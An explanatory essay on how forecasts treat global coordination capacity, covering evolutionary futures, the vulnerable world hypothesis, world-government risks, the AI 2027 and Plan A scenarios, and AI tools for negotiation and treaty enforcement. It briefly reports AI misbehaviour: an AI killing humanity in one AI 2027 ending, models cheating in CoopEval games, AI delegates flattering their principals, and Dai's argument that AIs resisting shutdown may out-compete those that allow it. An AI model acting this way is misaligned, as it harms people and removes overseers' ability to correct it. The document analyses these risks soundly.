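The philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored a similar process among digital minds, which run on computers. An employer could copy its most productive digital worker a thousand times, edit the copies, keep the best one and repeat. Assadi notes that the workers might become more focused, enjoy their work more, or become more afraid of doing it badly. In Bostrom's most extreme case, they stop being conscious at all because consciousness does not help them compete. This could happen only if unconscious minds can do the same work at least as cheaply, and nobody knows whether they can.

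Both forecasts assume that nobody can restrain the fastest competitor. If a government could cap the growth of colonies or forbid certain edits to digital minds, neither outcome would follow, even with the same technology.

### A lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that hardly anyone wants. States could do the same through strong multilateral coordination. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its rivals. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands had this kind of protection before long-distance shipping, because farmers could not reach them.

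If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

For illustration, if each of these probabilities is 0.6, the lower bound is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22 per cent.

The second probability should perhaps be higher, because whatever prevents a world government, such as distrust between great powers, is likely to make strong coordination harder too. Raising it to 0.9 gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.324.

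Suppose a forecaster assumes that coordination will stay as weak as it is today, with no world government and no strong multilateral coordination. The first two probabilities then become 1, and the bound equals the chance that defence has no strong advantage, which is 0.6. This is nearly triple the original figure, although the forecaster has not changed any belief about technology.

However, setting the first probability to 1 also requires assuming that no country will conquer the rest, because a conqueror could create a world government without anyone else's agreement. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 to about 15 per cent. If another burst of growth took a country from 15 to 95 per cent, it might be able to conquer the rest. With a 10 per cent chance of conquest, the bound falls from 0.6 to 0.54. A forecaster who holds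 coordination fixed therefore has to say whether the balance of power is also fixed.

The figure is only a lower bound because an evolutionary future remains possible even if one of the conditions is met. A world government might not stop the competition, or it might collapse. Even one that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life.

The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it does not, the 0.6 becomes 0.54. Weak coordination could itself make extinction more likely. If the chance of extinction or loss of control were 30 per cent, the bound on an evolutionary future would fall to 0.42, but only because those outcomes had become more likely. Forecasters should therefore report that chance alongside the bound.

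Assadi concludes that anyone who is very confident that humanity will choose its future must also be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. They need not be very confident about any particular condition. If each of the three probabilities were 0.2, the bound would be only 0.008.

### Are there other ways out?

The bound depends on the premise that nothing besides the three conditions can prevent an evolutionary future. The present seems to be a counterexample, because none of the conditions holds today, yet people make many choices that competition does not seem to reward. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make their economies more competitive.

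Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, people today can spend on things that give no competitive advantage because they have far more wealth than they need to survive, but wealth per person cannot grow forever. At 2 per cent a year, it would multiply by about 10⁸⁶ in ten thousand years, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the population kept rising after that growth stopped, people could end up near subsistence again. Second, technology now changes so quickly that competition has little time to weed out practices that are bad at any one stage, and it would have more time if technological change slowed.

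These reasons are fairly convincing for the very long run but not for the next century. Over a few decades, this kind of slack is a real fourth option.

AI could also keep a society's values from changing. AI systems need not die or age, and people could restore earlier copies if the systems' goals drifted. But a country that preserves its values this way can still lose to one that does not, so it may need one of the three conditions anyway, unless preserving its values puts it at no disadvantage. For example, colonists who love art could expand as fast as possible and make art later. But this works only if they can eventually stop competing safely, which again requires coordination or a defensive advantage.

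A single superpower might also be enough. It could prevent a few dangerous practices everywhere while leaving other states to govern themselves. Whether that counts as a world government depends on the definition. Assadi admits the boundaries are fuzzy and gives the example of the United States between 1781 and 1789, which could count as one state or several. The bound still holds as long as the forecaster counts every borderline case under one of the three conditions. If some cases fit none of them, the bound is too high. For example, a 20 per cent chance of some other way out when all three conditions are absent would lower it from 0.6 to 0.48.

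Hanson describes another borderline case in *The World Forager Elite*, on Overcoming Bias, where he asks why dozens of competing countries so often regulate new technologies in the same way. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it didn't. According to Hanson, most governments switched to lockdowns and masks within a short time during the Covid-19 pandemic, and none allowed trials that deliberately infected volunteers. He thinks that elites around the world talk until they reach a consensus, and that regulators then follow it because they would be blamed more for a failure if they had departed from it. He compares this with a band of foragers who settle disputes by gossip.

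If he is right, the world already has a form of coordination that can't be measured by counting treaties. Assadi mentions Hanson's idea that such an elite could gradually become a kind of world government. Hanson regrets the conformity because it prevents countries from trying different policies and learning which work best.

But countries may adopt similar policies without coordinating, either by copying whoever regulated a technology first or by reaching the same conclusions from the same accidents. Most of the examples also come from fields where regulators have more to fear from blame than from a foreign rival. The elite consensus has been much less effective on nuclear weapons and advanced chips, where governments fear each other. The consensus is therefore weak evidence that states could stop a race.

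### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Assadi is concerned about gradual change, but weak coordination could also lead to a sudden disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

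The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
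- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example | Would better coordination between states help? |
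|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Only if every state also polices its own people extremely well |
| **2a** | A few powerful actors gain by using a devastating technology | A nuclear power that strikes first escapes retaliation | Yes |
| **2b** | A great many actors each gain by doing a little damage | The climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is | Yes |
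| **0** | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment starts a reaction that destroys the planet | Not by itself, since well-coordinated actors would also go ahead |

Preventing Type 1 disasters requires extremely good policing. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, the world has about 8,000 such people. If police stopped 99 per cent of them, the remaining 80 would still destroy a city each. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, and AI reports suspicious behaviour to an officer. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

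Races fall under type 2a. Suppose the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had found a 1 per cent chance that testing it would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared Germany would not wait. Bostrom sees the same danger in a race for superintelligence, if a leading developer must either launch an AI before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless.

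The hypothesis is a conditional forecast. It predicts what will happen if governance stays roughly as it is, without predicting whether governance will stay that way. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the hypothesis is true, and a 40 per cent chance that the world leaves the default condition in time. Suppose also that, if the hypothesis is true, leaving always prevents devastation and staying always leads to it. The chance of devastation is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. A forecaster who assumes that governance never improves gets 50 per cent. Neither forecaster has made a mistake, because the first figure is the overall chance of devastation and the second is the chance without better governance.

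Bostrom doubts that an obvious danger is enough to make governments coordinate, because both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger but achieved only limited disarmament in several decades. A new danger might also leave too little time. If someone published a way to turn a laboratory result into a weapon, governments might have only days to respond and would have to rely on whatever institutions they had already built.

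The conclusion also depends on defence, because a vulnerability closes if people invent affordable protection against it, as Bostrom recognises. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critic of mass surveillance points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also deal with an engineered disease. This corresponds to Assadi's third condition. Bostrom wants researchers to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, but he does not think this would be enough if attackers had a lasting advantage.

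### Is the world vulnerable?

Hanson is sceptical that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to cause enormous harm. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has never seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the lethality of weapons rose dramatically up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and assault rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

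This is a good answer to the claim that the danger is already rising, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on a rising trend. One black ball from the urn is enough, and a long run of white ones does not rule it out. Still, if small groups have not become much more destructive during two centuries of rapid invention, that is some evidence that type 1 black balls are rare. It is little evidence about type 2a, since states have become enormously more destructive over the same period.

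Hanson also warns that extreme cases are a poor basis for law. A forecaster can imagine unlikely disasters that more government would prevent and others that it would cause, but has no good way to weigh them against each other. He complains that Bostrom looks harder for new benefits of strong governance than for new dangers.

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as it is. He thinks many people in science and technology assume they live in a friendly world, as he once did.

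Nielsen points out that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people could ever develop. Even if a cheap invention killed everyone, that would not prove the outcome had been nearly inevitable. But people can judge how plausible the hypothesis is from what they know of fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons, whose power was hard to foresee.

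To show how a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. Once somebody understood enough chemistry to start a fire, it might spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example is a reply to Hanson's demand for a trend, because the planet's historians would have found none before the first fire.

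The danger of an invention depends on people's defenses as well as the laws of nature. Whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, and a fire does less damage in a city with fireproof buildings and a fire brigade. A forecaster therefore has to specify the protective technology and institutions that exist when a dangerous invention arrives.

### The dangers of strong global governance

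Strong coordination has risks too, because the power to stop every dangerous project could also be used to suppress any opponent. Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try something better.

The economist Bryan Caplan explained on Econlib (2005) why a totalitarian world government might last. If past totalitarian states let future leaders learn from the outside world, those leaders might lose faith in the system, but if they shut it out, they risked falling behind their rivals. A world government would have no rivals and no outside world for its leaders to learn from, so it could let science and the economy stagnate. Stagnation might even make it more secure.

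In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson also writes that a world government seems fairly likely eventually, because people are so eager to decide their future together. It might decay, destroy itself or forbid the settlement of space. He used to think that present forms of government were too incompetent to manage a whole world for long. But he now worries about futarchy, a form of government he proposed, in which voters choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world government that used it might be very good at pursuing a bad goal. If its goal were to survive as long as possible while keeping people content, it might suppress all rivals while humanity slowly shrank towards extinction.

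Hanson has also discussed the risk that a world government might one day choose collective suicide. Even if this risk were small in any one year, it could add up over a very long time. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that war between states is the main cause of mass death, so disarmament under a world government would reduce the danger. Both could be right, since a world government could lower the risk of war while creating the risk Hanson describes.

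Bostrom offers several replies to those who fear surveillance. Engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies must approve its use and officials see only the information they need. Governments could build it but leave most of it switched off until an emergency. A careful project in calm times might also prevent a much worse one in a crisis. He concedes that even a system on standby would make oppression easier. He does not say whether strong global governance would be good overall, and suggests starting with narrower steps, such as tracking dangerous materials in biology laboratories.

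Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept universal surveillance and suspects there are alternatives. But he also asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it detects catastrophic threats while protecting freedom. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple has done relatively little harm even though it knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. Unlike Apple, however, a global police force would have the power to imprison him. Nobody has yet designed a system that meets Nielsen's standard.

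Stronger coordination therefore replaces some risks in a forecast with others. If a world government reduced the chance of devastation from 30 to 5 per cent but brought a 30 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, few people would call that a better forecast. Multilateral coordination may carry less of this danger, because several governments would have to go wrong at once. Assadi thinks it may be the more promising aim, although it is also easier for a single government to obstruct.

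### Two scenarios from the same forecasters

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published two detailed scenarios that differ greatly in the coordination they assume. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026.

| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Prediction | Recommendation |
| **United States and China** | They race, and in one ending make a deal after superintelligence arrives | They make a verified deal to slow down beforehand |
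| **Superintelligence arrives** | Around the end of 2027 | 2040 |
| **Result** | Human extinction, or a few people gain lasting power | People have time to make AI safe and spread its benefits and power widely |

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the leading American company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down enough to make its AI obedient, but a small group of people then controls it. In that ending, American and Chinese AIs negotiate a lasting deal between the two countries in 2028, and both sides help design an AI to enforce it. The rivals in *AI 2027* therefore coordinate only once superintelligence exists, whereas *Plan A* requires the two governments to agree years earlier.

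The second scenario begins from a similar race. According to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Their deal therefore accounts for a ten-year delay. The two scenarios' dates for superintelligence are about twelve years apart, but about two of those years come from the second scenario's later starting estimate, not from coordination.

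The deal bans runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and leaves about a decade for research on keeping AI under control. Life would still change very quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that would roughly double every year, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo's team thinks coordination could give the world time to prepare for superintelligence, but not prevent it forever.

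The 2040 date belongs to a plan the team recommends and considers plausible enough to aim for, and is not the team's prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander calls *Plan A* a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal and in 2040 with it, a 10 per cent chance of the deal gives an average date of 2031. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, but that would not change what he expects to happen if they do.

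The date also depends on the terms of the deal. In a discussion of the plan, one reader favoured strictly limiting the supply of computing hardware while letting research on algorithms continue, and thought the hardware limit alone might often add 15 to 30 years. Another feared that researchers would find a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. Others replied that the plan also includes major efforts to slow research on algorithms.

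Even if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it in secret. Neither could then reliably check on the other, and the deal would last only if both feared superintelligence enough to refrain anyway. A forecaster who assumes a deal in 2030 must therefore also explain what keeps it in force in 2035.

One criticism of *Plan A* is that it avoids the issue of bargaining over relative power. Both governments might prefer a slow, safe transition over a race but disagree about who should be stronger at the end. Because of the commitment problem, a country that expects to become weaker under the deal may refuse to sign. In Gan's model, even a slightly unequal split of influence makes the longest possible pause much shorter.

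Kokotajlo's team can reasonably answer that a recommendation should describe an agreement worth having, even if nobody yet knows how to get both sides to sign. That is a good defence of the plan, but the plan is incomplete as a forecast. Its ten-year delay follows from assuming that the two governments have already settled how to share power, and the terms they agree on could determine whether the delay lasts ten years or ten months.

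## Would advanced AI leave coordination capacity unchanged?

The governments in *Plan A* must negotiate and keep their deal with much the same abilities governments have now, but AI could change those abilities. In Fearon's account, rivals miss good bargains because they hide what they know and cannot guarantee how they will act later. AI could in principle help with both problems, but it could also make both worse.

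### Cheaper negotiation

A treaty among 150 countries involves 11,175 pairs of countries, and any pair may have something to trade. Diplomats cannot explore all of these possible trades, but software might. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a 2026 essay from the research non-profit Forethought, describes AI "delegates" that would each learn what one party wants, then communicate with a neutral system that searches for deals every side would accept. A simpler tool would interview up to 300 people separately and draft a statement that most of them could support. Forethought thinks this simpler tool is fairly feasible today, citing the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that researchers tested in 2024.

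Negotiation between governments is harder for AI to improve. Forethought concedes that nobody can yet make AI negotiation systems secure enough for high stakes, or ensure that an AI delegate pursues the real interests of the party it represents instead of telling that party what it wants to hear. Mathematical results also show that a party will sometimes gain by misleading even a neutral mediator.

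Easier negotiation also does not reduce the incentive to cheat. In Barrett's example, only two of 150 countries sign a treaty that would greatly benefit them all. The countries already know which deal would be best, so faster negotiators would not help.

But some coordination failures come from confusion or temper. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if leaders in Germany, Russia and Austria had understood that they were starting a total war. AI advisers that predicted consequences well could prevent such mistakes if leaders listened to them.

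### What happened when AI mediated

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators, human mediators and no mediator in 164 simulated disputes about a basketball jersey. A human played the seller and an AI played an angry buyer, and they argued over a refund, bad reviews and apologies. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most. Sellers earned up to $3 extra for a good deal and nothing extra if either side walked away.

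| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 55 | 47% |
| **None** | 59 | 54% |
| **Human** | 50 | 58% |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The AI had a clearer effect on how people argued. Sellers expressed less negative emotion after its messages, and it took 38 per cent of its opportunities to suggest a trade-off, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. There was also some evidence that sellers and buyers with different priorities got more out of their deals when the AI mediated.

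The human mediators were novices the researchers had recruited online, so beating them is a modest achievement. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports two studies in which an AI prepared people for mediation of a conflict between roommates. By the participants' own account, it prepared them about as well as professional mediators did.

We can infer little about rival states from these experiments. The jersey's seller had no reason to fear that a deal would leave the buyer strong enough to take everything the following year. The mediator also knew both sides' priorities, which governments usually try to conceal.

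### Intermediaries that can keep a secret

Governments might reveal more to an AI that could keep secrets. In Forethought's version, two organisations agree on a list of questions and hire an AI auditor. It reads all of one organisation's files, then tells both sides its answers and whether anyone seemed to be misleading it. The operators then delete the files. Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. Assadi's example is the United States, which might want to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack but cannot easily do so without helping an attacker.

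Such an audit could remove the risk of war in the earlier bargaining problem. A risked war because it did not know whether B's costs were low, in which case B would insist on $30 of the disputed $100, or high, in which case B would settle for $10. If B's costs are low, B can now let the auditor confirm it, and A will offer $30. If they are high, B will refuse the audit. A will infer from the refusal that B's costs are high and offer $10, which B will accept.

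But if B has high costs, it does worse than it would have by bluffing, so it has reason to oppose the arrangement. If B has low costs, it might also refuse because it fears the auditor will leak its war plans. A would then mistake the refusal for a sign of high costs, offer $10 and get a war. So the auditor has to be secure, and B has to believe it is.

A government could also fool the auditor by showing it forged records or omitting a secret data centre, and a mathematical proof about false records is worthless. Forethought considers this kind of monitoring technically difficult and suggests starting with legal and financial audits. One of its proposed first projects is an AI that tries to detect whether its surroundings are real or counterfeit.

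### Better monitoring against faster cheating

AI could also search satellite images, trade records and electricity use for signs of cheating, far more cheaply than human inspectors could. In Gan's model, cheaper monitoring makes a much longer pause possible.

AI can also help cheaters. Assadi warns that it may make deception more effective, so that nobody can trust the claims a bargain depends on. AI may also shorten the time available to respond. In the same model, if AI doubles the intensity of monitoring but halves the time a secret project needs to catch up, cheating is exactly as tempting as before.

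Nobody knows which effect will be larger. Advanced AI will probably help inspectors more with checking data centres than with checking research, which is much easier to hide.

### Machines that enforce a treaty

Better information would not solve the commitment problem. Suppose A and B can each hand their decision to a program that publicly commits to hold back if the other party has also handed over its decision, and to race otherwise. If B has handed over, A gets 3 by doing the same and at most 1 by keeping control. If B has not, A loses nothing by handing over, because its program will race. Both therefore hand over their decisions, and both programs hold back.

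In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea and several others on AI agents. They told six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to earn as many points as possible in four games in which each player gains by cheating. They scored the results on a scale where 0 per cent is what the players earn if everyone cheats and 100 per cent is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

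| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| **A single game with no help** | 7% |
| **New partner each round, whose own and past partners' records are visible** | 23% |
| **New partner each round, whose own record is visible** | 32% |
| **Same partner each round** | 59% |
| **A program that decides for those who hand over** | 70% |
| **Binding contracts with payments between players** | 80% |

The models drafted the programs and contracts and voted on them. Without help, the newer models cheated almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. So more capable AI does not automatically cooperate more. But when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the higher-scoring models became more common, results rose to at least 99 per cent with repeated play, programs or contracts, and fell to 2 per cent without any of them.

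The two best arrangements worked partly because the experimenters enforced them. A government could take back a decision it had handed to a program, or refuse to pay what it owed under a contract, but the models could do neither. Repeated play with the same partner most closely resembles relations between two states, but the models saw every move immediately, which rival governments do not.

States are also unequal. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes another test in which AI agents bargained and wrote their own contracts. The agents did poorly when their positions were asymmetric, as the positions of the United States and China are.

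Assadi discusses an idea from Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman for replacing the experimenter. Rivals could jointly build "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement without further orders. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* agree on something similar. A weaker machine could hold deposits and pay them out when somebody cheats. In the table for A and B, cheating gains A 2 points in the first year, so a deposit worth more than 2 points would deter A even if A cared nothing for later years. But no deposit is large enough if cheating can win a permanent lead.

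Rivals who build a machine together must also trust that neither has tampered with it. A 2015 programming contest based on an imaginary nuclear inspection showed that experts can read every line of a piece of software without noticing that it helps one side cheat. Writing the software so that its builders can prove how it behaves would help, but they could still misunderstand what they had proved.

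Another difficulty is how much power the machine needs. If it can only withhold money, a great power may accept the loss. If it can overpower both the United States and China, it is close to a world government, with the dangers that brings.

### Could AIs merge?

AI systems that represent rivals might not need a treaty. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them with two companies that want to work together. The companies can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which makes it harder to ensure that employees serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because they could build a third AI to pursue the aims of both.

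Suppose that A and B are AIs, that the payoffs in the table describe everything they want, and that the new AI gives their payoffs equal weight. Mutual restraint then scores 3, one side racing alone scores 2.5 and an open race scores 1, so the new AI chooses restraint, and no separate party remains who could cheat. But if A's payoffs get more than 60 per cent of the weight, the new AI prefers that A race while B holds back. B would then get nothing, so it would prefer an open race. A and B must therefore still bargain over the weight each one's payoffs get, which is the issue that *Plan A* leaves open.

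Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* and drew two conclusions that are worrying for people. Hanson had hoped that advanced AIs would respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep peace among themselves. Dai concluded that AIs won't need those laws if they can merge. He also concluded that an AI that lets people switch it off may be unable to merge with one that does not, which could put the safer AI at a competitive disadvantage.

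*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 reply, objects that AIs may have no explicit list of aims to combine, in which case Dai's proposal would be no easier for them than for people. It also compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Assadi agrees that today's kind of AI, which learns billions of numbers from data, may be as opaque to other AIs as human brains are to us. He adds that AIs might later redesign themselves to be easier to read because this would help them make deals.

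It is too early to rely on either outcome. Dai's argument depends on AIs being able to prove what their goals are, and researchers cannot yet reliably determine the goals of the models they train.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all the work people do, could preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without error. They also argue that institutions run by AGI could then pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

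To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution's yearly risk of collapse must be below about 0.7 in a million. At a yearly risk of one in a thousand, it has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. No human institution has a risk nearly as low as the first figure, but AI systems need not die, and an AGI could keep many identical copies of itself and correct any that changed.

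Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible; they don't predict that anyone will do it. Rivals would first have to agree on the institution's goals, unless one of them was strong enough to impose its own. AGI might therefore make an agreement last without making it any easier to reach. It would preserve a bad agreement just as reliably as a good one, and a mistake in the original instructions could last as long as the institution.

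### Would rivals come to want the same things?

Coordination could also become easier if people have less to fight about, and Assadi considers the argument that wealth will have this effect. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is the logarithm of their wealth, measured in multiples of what they need to survive, and that death counts as zero. A fight offers an 80 per cent chance of doubling their wealth and a 20 per cent chance of death. On these assumptions, the fight is worth it only for people with less than 16 times what they need to survive. Richer people would gain more wealth by winning, but each extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose.

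Assadi points out that this depends on present human psychology, which may change. It also fits consumption better than security, because two rich governments can both consume more but can't each be stronger than the other.

People might also come to agree about morality. Assadi describes three ways this could happen:

- Many political disagreements may really be about facts, such as which policies reduce poverty, and better social science could settle them.
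- If there are objective moral truths, people may discover them as they discovered the laws of physics.
- Even if there are none, people may reach similar values when they think carefully enough about their own.

Each of these is uncertain. In the last case, for example, people may reflect in different ways or start from values too different to converge. Moral agreement would also have to extend to whose interests count, because two governments can agree that a government should put its own citizens first and still go to war over an island.

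### How quickly would governments use these tools?

Even tools that work may take a long time to change what governments do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

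Something similar could happen with treaties. Suppose that analysis and drafting take up one fifth of a five-year negotiation, and AI does them ten times faster. The negotiation still takes 4.1 years, because ministers have to consult their allies and legislatures have to vote. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. Diplomacy is very open-ended, since it may take decades to find out whether a treaty was a good one.

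In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects AI's effects to unfold over decades, not months or years. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses, which have a commercial reason to use them.

This delay is worrying because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it has trained it, without waiting for a legislature. The race could therefore speed up years before the institutions meant to restrain it do. The earliest users of coordination tools may also be people who would misuse them. Forethought warns that the tools could help companies collude against the public or help a small group plan a coup. A secure, confidential intermediary would also be useful to a price-fixing cartel.

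### What each view implies for constant capacity

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a forecaster can reasonably hold states' coordination capacity constant for the next several years, and perhaps for a decade or two. Their view gives no reason to hold it constant for centuries. They also think existing institutions need serious reform to keep working, so capacity could fall if governments neglect them.

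If AI mainly makes negotiation easier, states may sign many more agreements, but mostly on problems where they have little incentive to cheat. A forecaster could then assume that capacity to solve the hardest problems will stay constant and still expect the number of treaties to rise.

Converging preferences would make the problems easier without raising capacity. If A and B each came to care about the other's results as much as their own, each would value mutual restraint in the table at 6 and cheating on a restrained partner at 5. They would no longer have a reason to cheat, although their ability to punish or monitor each other had not changed.

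Secure auditors, treaty machines and merging would raise coordination capacity, possibly very quickly. A forecaster who assumes AI powerful enough to design new weapons and run whole economies, but leaves verification as it was in 2026, needs to explain why nobody used the same AI to check agreements. Possible explanations include opacity, better deception and shorter warning times. If these outweigh the improvements, capacity would fall, and assuming it stays constant would be too optimistic.

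Finnveden and colleagues' argument implies that coordination capacity could one day stay constant for a very long time, at whatever level the builders of the lasting institution had reached. It would be right to assume today's level only if they built the institution without first getting better at coordinating.

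## How can a forecast hold coordination capacity fixed?

A forecaster who assumes that coordination will stay as it is today has to specify what stays the same, which could be the institutions, the ability to solve a problem of a given difficulty, the success rate or the rate of improvement. These assumptions lead to different forecasts once the problems get harder.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

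Suppose governments need three years to agree on a rule for a dangerous technology, about as long as the EU took to pass its AI Act. Suppose also that they now have six years between the first clear warning and serious harm, and that this period halves every 20 years as technology speeds up. The table uses these illustrative numbers to show how long governments would need under each assumption.

| What stays the same | Years needed now | In 20 years | In 40 years | When rules start to come too late |
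|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Institutions** | 3 | 3.7 | 4.5 | After about 16 years |
| **Ability** | 3 | 3 | 3 | After 20 years |
| **Rate of improvement** | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | After about 28 years |
| **Success rate** | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Never |
| **Years available** | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | |

A forecaster who assumes only that institutions will not change has fixed the treaties, organisations and voting rules, but has left open whether they will work better or worse over time. In the table, negotiations take 1 per cent longer each year, because a body that decides by consensus has more and more members with a stake in the technology. Negotiations might instead get shorter as officials gain practice.

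In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, an agreement can fail even though its terms never change. As compute grows, the country that is behind needs less time to catch up in secret, until the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

If governments' ability stays the same, they will always need three years for this rule. Holding ability fixed best matches the definition of coordination capacity, because it separates what governments can do from how hard their problems are.

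Improvement of 1 per cent a year, the rate in the table, only postpones the failure. To keep up with the shrinking warning time, governments would have to shorten negotiations by about 3.4 per cent a year. The past rate of improvement is also uncertain, because it depends largely on the starting year chosen. State capacity rose in most countries between 1975 and 2015 but seems to have grown little since 2000.

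The success rate can stay the same only if governments negotiate faster and faster. States have coped with most dangers so far, and anyone who expects them to keep succeeding at the same rate is assuming that they will agree four times as fast in 40 years. In this example, that is the most optimistic of the four assumptions, though it may look like an assumption of no change.

### Why the choice matters more over long horizons

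Suppose a problem that could have disastrous and permanent consequences comes up every five years on average, and states fail to solve one in a hundred. The hazard rate for such a failure is then 0.2 per cent a year. These numbers are also illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Hazard rate | Chance of failure in 10 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Falls by 1 per cent a year** | 1.9% | 12% | 18% |
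| **Stays at 0.2 per cent** | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| **Rises by 1 per cent a year** | 2.1% | 29% | Almost 100% |

With a constant hazard, the chance of getting through one year is 0.998, and the chance of getting through a century is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. If the hazard falls by 1 per cent a year, the yearly rates add up to

0.002 + 0.002 × 0.99 + 0.002 × 0.99² + … = 0.002/0.01 = 0.2,

however many years there are. The total chance of failure therefore never exceeds about 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 per cent.

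The three totals range from 18 per cent to near certainty after a thousand years, but they are almost identical after ten, so a decade of experience could hardly show which path the world is on.

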